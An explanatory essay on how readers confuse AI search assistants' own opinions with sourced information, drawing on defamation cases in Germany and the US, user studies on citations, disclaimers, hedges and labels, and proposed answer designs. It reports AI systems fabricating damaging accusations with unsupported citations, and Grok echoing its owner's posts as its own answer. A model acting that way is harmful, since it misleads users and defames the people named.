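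The group noticed at once because the reply appeared under Meta AI's name and a machine can't have a child. The praise for the school was less obviously false. If Meta AI hadn't mentioned a child, readers could have mistaken the praise for a summary of what parents thought.

### A joke and a borrowed view

In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, someone searched for help with cheese sliding off pizza. The summary suggested mixing some non-toxic glue into the sauce. People quickly traced the idea to a joke a Reddit user posted 11 years earlier. Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, wrote that some summaries had drawn on sarcastic forum posts, and that Google would limit its use of such material where it could produce misleading advice. Reid also warned that many of the circulating screenshots were fake.

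The glue advice came from a retrieved page and was not the assistant's own opinion. The summary repeated a joke without the context that marked it as one, such as the forum and the surrounding comments. People who shared the screenshots saw that the advice was absurd. Nobody knows how often people followed forum advice that was equally baseless but sounded sensible.

In July 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, then answered "Israel". xAI later explained that, when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match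 the company's view. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this.

Willison could see where the answer came from because the app displayed Grok's searches. Someone who read only the one-word answer might have taken it for Grok's own judgment or for the result of a broad search of the evidence. The first mistake is almost the reverse of treating a chat persona's opinion as a search result, since a reader could credit the assistant with an opinion it had retrieved from its owner. A reader therefore needs to know whose page an opinion came from and how the system chose that page, as well as whether it came from a web page at all.

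### A verdict on two publishers

A German case from January 2026 comes closest to an opinion passing as a search result. Someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* (scam), which Google's autocomplete suggested after the shop's name. The AI Overview's answer was yes, the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam and what readers could do about it. The linked source, a law firm's warning about another company, didn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

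"Known for dubious business practices" is an opinion, and it rested mainly on a connection to other companies that none of the linked pages made. But it looked like a finding because it had a supporting link and no "I". It had none of the oddities that gave away Sydney and the imaginary parent, and a reader without inside knowledge of the publisher would have had to open the link to discover the mismatch. The court's ruling doesn't record how many people read the summary or whether any of them believed it.

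The two companies went to court, where Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that the links made this clear to users. In May, Munich's regional court (LG München I, 2026) disagreed and treated the summary as Google's own statement, because the AI had organised the answer in its own words and added advice. The summary also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

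Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. It compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The summary made sense by itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users would normally have no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

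The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims and to pay 80% of the court costs. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that the ruling was not yet final and that Google said it would appeal.

### When the law calls an answer an opinion

Courts usually give opinions more protection than factual claims because nobody can prove an opinion false. In *Search King v. Google*, a company that sold advertising on highly ranked websites sued Google for interfering with its business contracts. It claimed that Google had deliberately lowered its PageRank, the score Google used for a page's importance. A federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the case in 2003 because a PageRank was Google's opinion of a site's significance. Although the calculation might follow a formula, no one could prove the score false. The US Constitution's protection of free speech therefore covered it, even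 if Google had acted on purpose.

Users don't necessarily treat a ranking as an opinion, and the students in Pan and colleagues' experiment relied heavily on rankings. The Oklahoma court didn't need to consider such reliance, because it was deciding only whether anyone could prove the score wrong.

The Munich court also classified part of Google's answer, the phrase "known for dubious business practices", as opinion, but this didn't help Google. The phrase combined a factual claim, that many people knew of the practices, with a judgment that they were dubious. The judges treated all of it as opinion and then weighed Google's right to express it against the harm to the publishers.

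LG München I counted it against Google that the opinion rested mainly on a supposed connection with companies to which the publishers had no ties. It also counted against Google that an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it didn't express a conviction that anyone at Google held. The court saw the summary mostly as part of Google's business and only secondarily as a contribution to public debate.

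The two rulings apply different countries' laws, and a low score is much milder than an accusation of fraud. Even so, the Munich reasoning would make it harder for a search company to defend a damaging answer as merely its assistant's view. It would probably not affect a remark like "I'd skip it", which doesn't accuse anyone.

The publishers lost on one point that bears on misattribution. They wanted the court to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither summary contained those words. The court held that, at most, readers might draw that conclusion. A company can be liable for what its assistant writes, but is much less likely to be liable for an opinion that readers form from it.

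### Grok's promise to stick to the facts

A persona's description of itself can also influence a court. On 6 August 2025, Grok answered a user on X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, which supposedly got a large share of its money from the federal government. The post cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports.

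Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and xAI offered no evidence that it did. In September, Hamburg's regional court issued a preliminary injunction against the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court saw no reason to assume that users would discount a statement just because an AI had written it. It reasoned that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. The court also held xAI responsible because it had presented the statements on its own account.

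The order cites no evidence for that theory of how a persona gains credibility. The theory is plausible, but self-promotion can also backfire, as it did for the self-praising computer tutor. The order is also short, the court issued it without a hearing, and the published copy lists its finality as unknown.

### What the warnings told one journalist

OpenAI won the first American ruling on a chatbot's alleged libel, largely because of what the journalist who read the chatbot's claim knew. In 2023, that journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open the link. After more attempts, it produced a summary saying that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. The lawsuit contained no such accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI.

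Under Georgia law, the test is whether people could reasonably understand a statement as describing actual facts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Judge Tracie Cason applied this test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, which was unusual. Goldman (2025) notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots make things up and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. ABA Journal reports that he never published it.

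ChatGPT had also warned Riehl about that particular answer. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes Cason's finding that ChatGPT had told Riehl it couldn't access the internet or the complaint, and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. In May 2025, Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the accusation as fact.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, counts Cason's finding that a reasonable reader would not believe the accusation as one of three independent grounds for OpenAI's win. The other two concerned whether OpenAI was at fault and whether Walters could recover damages. OpenAI would therefore have won even without that finding.

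The reasoning doesn't apply well to a search assistant. ChatGPT told Riehl, in effect, that its summary couldn't have come from the document. A search assistant that has just opened several pages has no reason to give that warning, and its links suggest that its summary did come from those pages. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would remain, but users couldn't learn from it that a particular sentence has no source.

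### Two American cases still open

Google has relied on *Walters* to defend itself against a lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He says that Google's chatbots invented sexual assault accusations against him and a criminal record, sometimes with made-up sources. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the Delaware case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

Adams gave two reasons why *Walters* didn't settle the case before her. Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, while Adams had only the complaint and had to assume it was true. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that anyone believed the statement. Google argued that its warnings would stop any reasonable person from relying on the answers. Adams left that question for later because she couldn't tell how prominent the warnings were, what they said, or whether the people who saw the claims about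 Starbuck had also seen the warnings.

The complaint describes two people who approached Starbuck in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations were true. A Google AI tool had led the other to believe that Starbuck took part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. If the account is accurate, only the first person checked the claim. Neither example involves an opinion, and the ruling doesn't establish that either conversation took place.

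*Keene v. Google*, a case in federal court in Illinois, is about AI Overviews. James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired a television series, says that a summary in May 2025 described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". He says in his complaint that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. Because the sentence itself named Wikipedia, a reader wouldn't need to guess which claims a link badge covered.

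According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google argued in January 2026 that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts. The judge let part of Keene's defamation suit go ahead in September, finding that the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended version on 14 October, with examples from as late as September. Google had not answered it when that report was published.

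After losing in Munich, Google took a different tone, with a spokesperson telling DW that the vast majority of AI Overviews were accurate. That claim is consistent with a warning that some answers are wrong.

### Customers who walked away

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has made the clearest allegation that people acted on an AI Overview. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after reading on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company.

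Google's summary cited numerous sources for the claim, but according to the complaint none of the linked pages reported such a lawsuit. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* adds that four of the company's officers are also suing, because some summaries named them. If the complaint is right, the customers' mistake cost Wolf River sales, and those lost sales are stronger evidence of reliance than a rating on a seven-point scale. But the complaint is one side's account. The customers may also have seen other pages in their searches, and people who cancel a contract don't always give their full reasons.

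Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court. A federal judge sent it back because Google had missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. That ruling settled only which court would hear the case. There is no reported decision yet on how a reasonable reader would have understood the summary.

### Reasonable readers and real ones

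The "reasonable reader" is a legal standard judges use to decide how people are entitled to take a statement. It doesn't measure how many people took it that way. The courts that have ruled used different versions of this reader, and most had little evidence about real readers.

| Case | Reader the court considered | Evidence about actual readers |
|---|---|---|
| Walters | Someone with Riehl's knowledge who had seen the same warnings | Riehl, who checked |
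| Campact | The average reader of the post | None cited |
| Munich publishers | A sensible average user | None cited |
| Starbuck | Left open | Two people described in the complaint |
| Keene | Left open | People named in the complaint as having seen similar results |
| Wolf River | No reported ruling | Customers who, according to the complaint, cancelled |

*Walters* is the only one of these cases with tested evidence of how a reader responded. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) notes that Walters failed to show that Riehl believed the accusation. But one well-informed journalist's reaction is weak evidence about the public, and someone who had never heard of the lawsuit might have believed the accusation.

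Pew's click records from real products suggest that the Munich court was right to expect few users to open the links. The court also assumed that users believe the summary, but click records can't show whether they do.

A judge can also have good reasons to choose a standard that doesn't match how most people behave. Holding Google responsible for what a hasty reader would believe protects the publishers even if most readers are careful, and expecting a journalist to heed warnings protects OpenAI even if many journalists wouldn't. A survey finding that most people behave differently wouldn't make either standard wrong as law.

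Such a survey would still be useful. Courts in trademark disputes often hear evidence from surveys of whether shoppers confuse two brands. A researcher could similarly show people the Munich summary, with its link, and ask who had judged the publisher's practices dubious: the law firm, its customers or Google's AI.

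## Designs that keep opinion apart from sourced information

Readers wouldn't have had to guess who called the Munich publisher's practices dubious if Google's results page had shown them. A search company can make the source of a claim clearer by moving the links, adding a warning, rewording the answer, labelling opinions or checking each sentence against its source. It can also stop the assistant from giving opinions in search.

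A good design would stop users from giving an opinion extra weight because it seems to come from a web page, without reducing their belief in well-sourced facts. Most experiments can't show whether a design does this, because they measured trust in a whole answer. If a warning makes users doubt a sourced tram fare as much as an opinion like "I'd skip it", they have become more cautious but no better at telling sourced facts from opinions.

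### Moving the sources

*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested five layouts with 394 Americans. Each participant chatted with an assistant to research one of three disputed questions, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. All five versions used the same Perplexity model, which searched the web. One version hid its sources, while the other four showed each source's title, website and a short extract in different places.

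| Layout | Where the source details appeared | Hovers over sources, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button at the start of the reply | 3.8 |
| Hover card | In a pop-up over each citation badge | 5.2 |
| Footer | In cards below the reply | 26.7 |
| Sidebar | In cards beside the text that cited them | 24.0 |

People hovered over sources far more often when the details were already on the screen. But most people never opened a source, and clicks per person across the layouts ranged from 0.32 with the hover card to 0.85 with the collapsible list. The hover card may have had the fewest clicks because people learned as much as they wanted from its preview.

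Hovering over a card is weak evidence that a reader checked the source, because the cards in the footer and sidebar took up part of the screen and the mouse could cross them on its way to something else. Still, a visible extract can help a reader who never clicks. If the card beside "I'd skip it" showed only a list of fares, the reader might notice that the tram operator had given no such advice.

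The sidebar also seemed to make the assistant more persuasive. It was the only layout that changed people's agreement with the claim they were researching significantly more than the version without sources did. He and Liu think that keeping sources in view beside the text may make it more persuasive. So a layout meant to help readers question an answer could lead more of them to accept it.

This finding is less certain than the one about hovering. The statistical model let the effect of each layout vary with the number of citations, and the published figure seems to describe a sidebar with no citations in it. Taken literally, it means that such a sidebar raised the odds of a larger change in agreement more than sixfold. The model implies that a sidebar with 20 citations about doubled the odds and one with about 32 had no effect, though this decline could be due to chance. The model also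 adjusted for how often people hovered and clicked, which the layout had changed. Because the assistant wrote its answers live, people with different layouts didn't read the same text.

People who saw sources in the footer or sidebar reported learning less than people who saw no sources, but He and Liu estimate that this disadvantage disappeared when the answers had roughly 25 citations. A company could respond by adding links, but more links make it more likely that one will appear beside an opinion it doesn't support.

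No layout can fix a misplaced citation marker. A sidebar lines up its cards with the markers in the text, so if the tram reply's only marker follows "I'd skip it", the operator's page will appear next to the opinion.

### Warning the reader

General warnings are easy to add because the same words can go under every answer. ChatGPT, for example, displays a warning that it can make mistakes, with a suggestion to check important information. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar warning with 508 people in Germany in October 2023. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a chatbot's answers on the subject. Some first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality.

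The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Although 55% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the warning's subject, the results were similar without them. People's existing attitudes to chatbots were far more strongly related to their ratings than the warning was.

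The information about sunscreen was correct, so ignoring the warning did no harm. The experiment shows that the warning didn't make people doubt sound information, but it can't show whether the warning would have protected them from a mistake. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the warning may have been too generic. It also didn't indicate which sentences deserved more doubt.

Naming a different speaker had a clearer effect. In a second experiment with 1,059 people, the sunscreen information was attributed to a human scientist for some and to a chatbot for others. On a seven-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 5.64 for the scientist and 5.11 for the chatbot, and the credibility of the information averaged 5.38 and 4.96. The text ended by recommending sunscreen with nanoparticles, and Greussing and colleagues think people may have considered a scientist better qualified to make that recommendation.

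This resembles mistaking an assistant's advice for a human expert's. A reader who thinks a travel writer wrote "I'd skip it" might give the advice less weight after learning that the assistant wrote it. The sunscreen results suggest that the drop could be small, though a travel writer has less authority than a scientist, and participants rated the whole text, not just its recommendation.

A warning prominent enough to notice can also be distracting. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), which argues that AI disclaimers can create overconfidence, set out to compare warnings in different positions around short pieces of advice. After a pilot, the researchers removed a red border from the warning at the top because it distracted participants.

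Models can also put warnings in the answer itself. On medical questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and found that 11% said the model wasn't qualified to give medical recommendations. The two studies used different questions, so the higher figure doesn't show that disclaimers have become more common again.

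Far more of the mental health answers (85%) recommended consulting a professional. That advice is useful, but readers can't tell from it whether the suggestions before it came from a medical website or from the model.

### Hedging in the first person

An assistant can also express doubt in the sentence that needs it. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this with 404 people in September 2023 (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions.

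For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
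| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

The people without the AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% agreement with those answers indicates how often the others might have reached them by themselves. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and increased accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly on either measure, so the advantage of first-person hedges is less certain than the table suggests.

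The hedges appeared at random, whether or not the answer was right. They may have helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Because the AI was wrong half the time, almost any reason to check would help. If an assistant is nearly always right, random hedges will mostly waste people's time and may lead them to reject correct answers.

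First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them. Hedging some answers may also make the others, including any unhedged opinions, seem more certain. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the answers that had no hedge, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges at all, though this difference could be chance.

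Writing in the first person isn't enough to make readers cautious. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those beginning "I would answer it's" and 96% of those beginning "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so there may have been only about 25 responses for each phrase, but the gaps are very wide. An opinion such as "I'd skip it" is closer to "I would answer it's" than to "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

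Uncertainty is different from opinion, since an assistant can be unsure about a fact from a web page and sure of its own recommendation. "I'm not sure, but I'd skip it" might reduce the advice's influence, but a reader could still think the advice came from a hesitant reviewer. An impersonal version, such as "It's not clear whether the ride is worth it," could cause more confusion because it sounds like a summary of mixed reviews.

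Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cites this experiment and offers designers first-person hedges as one example of how to reduce over-reliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and recommends testing them with a product's actual users. For opinions, the wording to test would have to show where the view comes from as well as how certain it is, as in "None of these pages recommends skipping it, but I would."

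### Opinion labels in the news

Newspapers have long labelled opinion articles, and researchers have tested whether this works online. *The effects of transparency cues on news source credibility online* (Otis, 2022) used an imitation Google results page, the closest setting to a search assistant. The 389 participants saw left- or right-leaning headlines attributed to CNN, Fox News or no named organisation. Some saw labels on the opinion articles, and others saw the same stories without labels.

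The labels made the news organisations more credible to both liberals and conservatives. Otis's analysis suggests this happened because the labels helped people distinguish news from opinion. Readers may give a publisher credit for being open about which is which.

A search company might welcome that result, since labelling opinions could make people trust its assistant more, but the added trust could also be a problem. The experiment measured the news organisation's credibility, so it doesn't show whether the labels made the opinions themselves more or less convincing. If a label on "I'd skip it" makes the assistant seem honest, readers may believe the advice more even though they know it is an opinion. The label would then reduce misattribution but leave borrowed authority unchanged or increase it.

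*The Effects of Opinion Labels on News Source Credibility Online*, the dissertation behind this work, includes a second experiment in which 275 people saw stories from several news organisations at once. Making the labels more prominent had no effect there. Simply enlarging the word "Opinion" might therefore do little on a page that mixes sources.

*Story labels alone won't restore trust* (Manafy, 2019) describes a Center for Media Engagement study in which 45% of participants didn't notice whether an article had a label. The share was about the same whether it had one or not. When asked about the label, most people thought it was "news". If users of search assistants have a similar default, they will assume that an unlabeled sentence came from the web, and they may assume the same when they miss a label.

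Only 24% of people correctly remembered a label above the article, but 66% remembered one within the article that explained what the label meant. Neither kind changed how much people trusted the story. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports two experiments with the same pattern, possibly including some of the same data. It concludes that labels are weak mental shortcuts, if readers use them as shortcuts at all.

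These findings don't necessarily conflict with Otis's, because a reader can think better of a news organisation that labels its opinion pieces without changing their view of a particular article. The findings also suggest that an assistant should explain its label in a few words, beside the sentence it applies to.

The label "Opinion" would be too vague in a search assistant's reply. On a newspaper's website, it means the opinion of the article's named author. Beside "I'd skip it", it could mean the assistant's opinion or a reviewer's, which is the confusion the label is supposed to prevent. "Assistant's view, not from the linked pages" is longer but clearer.

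A label can also inform readers without changing what most of them do, as happened with the "Sponsored" labels on book recommendations. That would be a failure if the label were meant to reduce the assistant's influence, but would matter less if it were meant to show people whose advice they were taking.

### Checking every sentence

All of these labels depend on knowing which sentences are the assistant's opinions. The model could label its own sentences as it writes, but it might label them wrongly. An alternative is a separate check on the finished answer, which works as follows:

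1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Take each sentence and find the passages that the assistant cited for it.
3. Ask whether any of those passages supports the sentence, meaning that someone who accepted the passage would have to accept the sentence too.
4. If one does, attach a citation marker that leads to that passage.
5. If none does, remove any marker and show the sentence as the assistant's view.

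A second language model can carry out the third step by giving each sentence-passage pair a score from 0 to 1. The system then attaches a marker if the best score is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.8.

For the tram reply, the check would compare "A single ride costs €3.20" with the operator's fare page and attach a link. It would find no passage that supports "I'd skip it", so it would present that sentence as the assistant's view. "Reviewers mostly love the views" is harder to check because each review supports only a small part of it. The check has to compare the sentence with all the reviews together, or it would wrongly present the summary as the assistant's opinion.

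The last step also treats every unsupported sentence as an opinion. If the assistant got the fare wrong and wrote €2.30, the operator's page wouldn't support it, and the reader would see a factual error labeled as an opinion, "Assistant's view: a single ride costs €2.30". A better version would first separate judgments from checkable claims, then correct or remove any claim without support. Some sentences contain both, such as "At €3.20, the ride is overpriced", and the system would have to split them.

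Even a good checker makes mistakes. Suppose an assistant writes 100 sentences. The cited passages support 80 of them, and the other 20 are the assistant's own opinions. A checker that recognises 95% of the supported sentences and wrongly finds support for 10% of the opinions would mislabel four supported sentences and two opinions.

| | Shown with a link | Shown as the assistant's view |
|---|---|---|
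| 80 supported sentences | 76 | 4 |
| 20 opinions | 2 | 18 |

Most readers would be better off with this design than with a single badge at the end. But the two opinions that passed the check could be more misleading than before, because readers would have learned that a link means a sentence has been checked. Also, 4 of the 22 sentences shown as the assistant's view came from web pages. Raising the threshold would let fewer opinions pass but would present more facts as opinions. The automated checker in the audit of medical summaries erred in that direction.

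A different problem arises when a cited page contains an opinion. Suppose one of the retrieved pages is a travel column advising people to skip the tram. The column supports "I'd skip it", so the checker attaches a link. The link is accurate, but readers may now treat someone's opinion as an established finding. The reply should name its source, as in "A travel columnist advises skipping it". The checker may not recognise the column as opinion, because websites don't always label it. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Reporters' Lab study finds poor labeling on news sites* examined articles from 49 publications and found that labelling was often poor.

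The check also can't show why the assistant gave an opinion or whether it chose its sources fairly, only that the cited page supports the sentence. A model could generate a recommendation against the tram and then search for a columnist who agrees, ignoring ten who don't. Grok's one-word answer on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict could have passed the check with a link to one of Elon Musk's posts.

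A sentence can match its source and still be false. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) examined 100 replies in which Microsoft's Bing Copilot supported a false health claim. In 24 of them, Copilot agreed without qualification, largely because the article it had retrieved did too. Those replies could pass a check that compares each sentence with its source. The one-sided AI summaries about raw milk could also pass, because their slant came from what they left out.

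The check also takes time and computing power. Checking ten sentences against one cited passage each takes ten comparisons, but checking each sentence against eight whole pages takes 80. An assistant that displays its answer as it writes would have to delay each sentence or add the markers afterwards, when some people may have finished reading.

Li and Aral's highlighting experiment suggests that readers may lose less trust in an assistant that marks its opinions if the display also marks the supported sentences. A neutral label such as "Assistant's view" might also worry readers less than orange highlighting did.

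### What the companies' rules ask for

A company can also control its models' opinions by setting rules for them. OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for how models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) states that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". Developers and users can override most of the guidelines, so a search product built on an OpenAI model may behave differently from ChatGPT.

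Advising someone against a tram ride isn't necessarily steering with an agenda, since the person asked and OpenAI gains nothing either way. OpenAI (2025) sets stricter rules for legal, medical and financial questions. The assistant should provide information without giving the kind of definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. It should also briefly state that it isn't a professional, recommend seeing one, or do both. Most of the answers in *Curbside Chatbots* would meet this last requirement because they recommended a professional, though few contained a disclaimer.

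In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. In the approved reply, the assistant declines to give direct financial advice, then suggests that broad index funds suit most people better than individual stocks. It also offers to look up analysts' reports and set out the case for and against Acme. Under the Spec, a reply that only refuses to give advice is a violation.

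The approved reply therefore includes the assistant's own judgment that index funds suit most people better, without a source. Many financial experts would agree, but a reader can't tell whether the assistant found this view on a web page. The rule limits how personal and definitive the advice is but doesn't require the assistant to show where it came from, so readers could still misattribute the general views of an assistant that follows the rule.

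The broader aim in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is for its model, Claude, to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest and thoughtful. These aims could conflict on the tram question, where the visitor wants a clear recommendation but an honest assistant wouldn't imply that reviewers had made it if they hadn't. The assistant could satisfy both aims by saying, "None of the reviews advises it, but I'd skip the ride."

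Google says it limits AI Overviews on sensitive topics. Withholding a summary removes the assistant's opinion from the results page, but it also removes the sourced facts. The limit doesn't cover everyday judgments, such as whether a tram is worth riding, because those aren't sensitive.

A company could instead let the assistant answer in search but never give recommendations of its own. The company could then argue more convincingly that it was only passing on other people's information, as Google tried to argue in Munich. A court might still reject that argument, because the Munich judges also objected to how the AI had organised and worded the information.

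Many users would find an assistant that never gives opinions less useful. People who wanted a quick phone recommendation were annoyed when an assistant asked them questions first, and they might be more annoyed if it never gave one. They could ask a stand-alone chatbot instead, which might give an opinion without links to check. A ban on explicit opinions also wouldn't prevent one-sided summaries.

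### The tram reply in three designs

The original reply gave the fare, summarised the reviews and added "I'd skip it", with one link badge at the end. Using links and a label to separate the opinion would produce something like this, with the words in brackets standing for link badges:

> A single ride costs €3.20 (tram operator). Reviewers mostly love the views and complain about the queues (12 reviews).
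>
> Assistant's view, not from the linked pages: I'd skip it.

This version is easy to scan, and its label is self-explanatory, like the one newsreaders remembered best. But the label and badges may disappear when someone copies the text into a message or listens to it through a smart speaker. A friend who received only "I'd skip it" wouldn't know where the advice came from.

Changing the wording avoids that problem because the explanation is part of the sentence:

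> The tram operator charges €3.20 for a single ride. Reviewers mostly love the views and complain about the queues. None of them advises skipping the ride, but I would advise it for a short visit, because the queues could take up too much of your day.

The reader learns who supplied each part and can weigh the reason for the advice. Someone staying for a month, for example, can see that the advice doesn't apply to them. This may also help people remember that the advice against the ride came from the assistant, though a memory test would have to confirm it. But the reply is about twice as long as the original, which may bother readers who want a quick answer. It also adds a factual claim, that none of the reviewers advises skipping the ride. If the assistant hasn't checked every review, that claim could be wrong and give readers false confidence about where the opinion came from, so this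 design still needs something like the sentence check.

The third version gives no recommendation:

> A single ride costs €3.20 (tram operator). Reviewers mostly love the views and complain about the queues (12 reviews). The ride may suit you if you like old trams and have time to wait.

This reply is less likely than "I'd skip it" to make a visitor who loves old trams miss the ride. But its last sentence still contains an unsourced judgment about who would enjoy the tram. The assistant also decided what the visitor should consider by mentioning the wait and not the price. Those choices are harder to label than an opinion that begins with "I", and a reader may not notice them.
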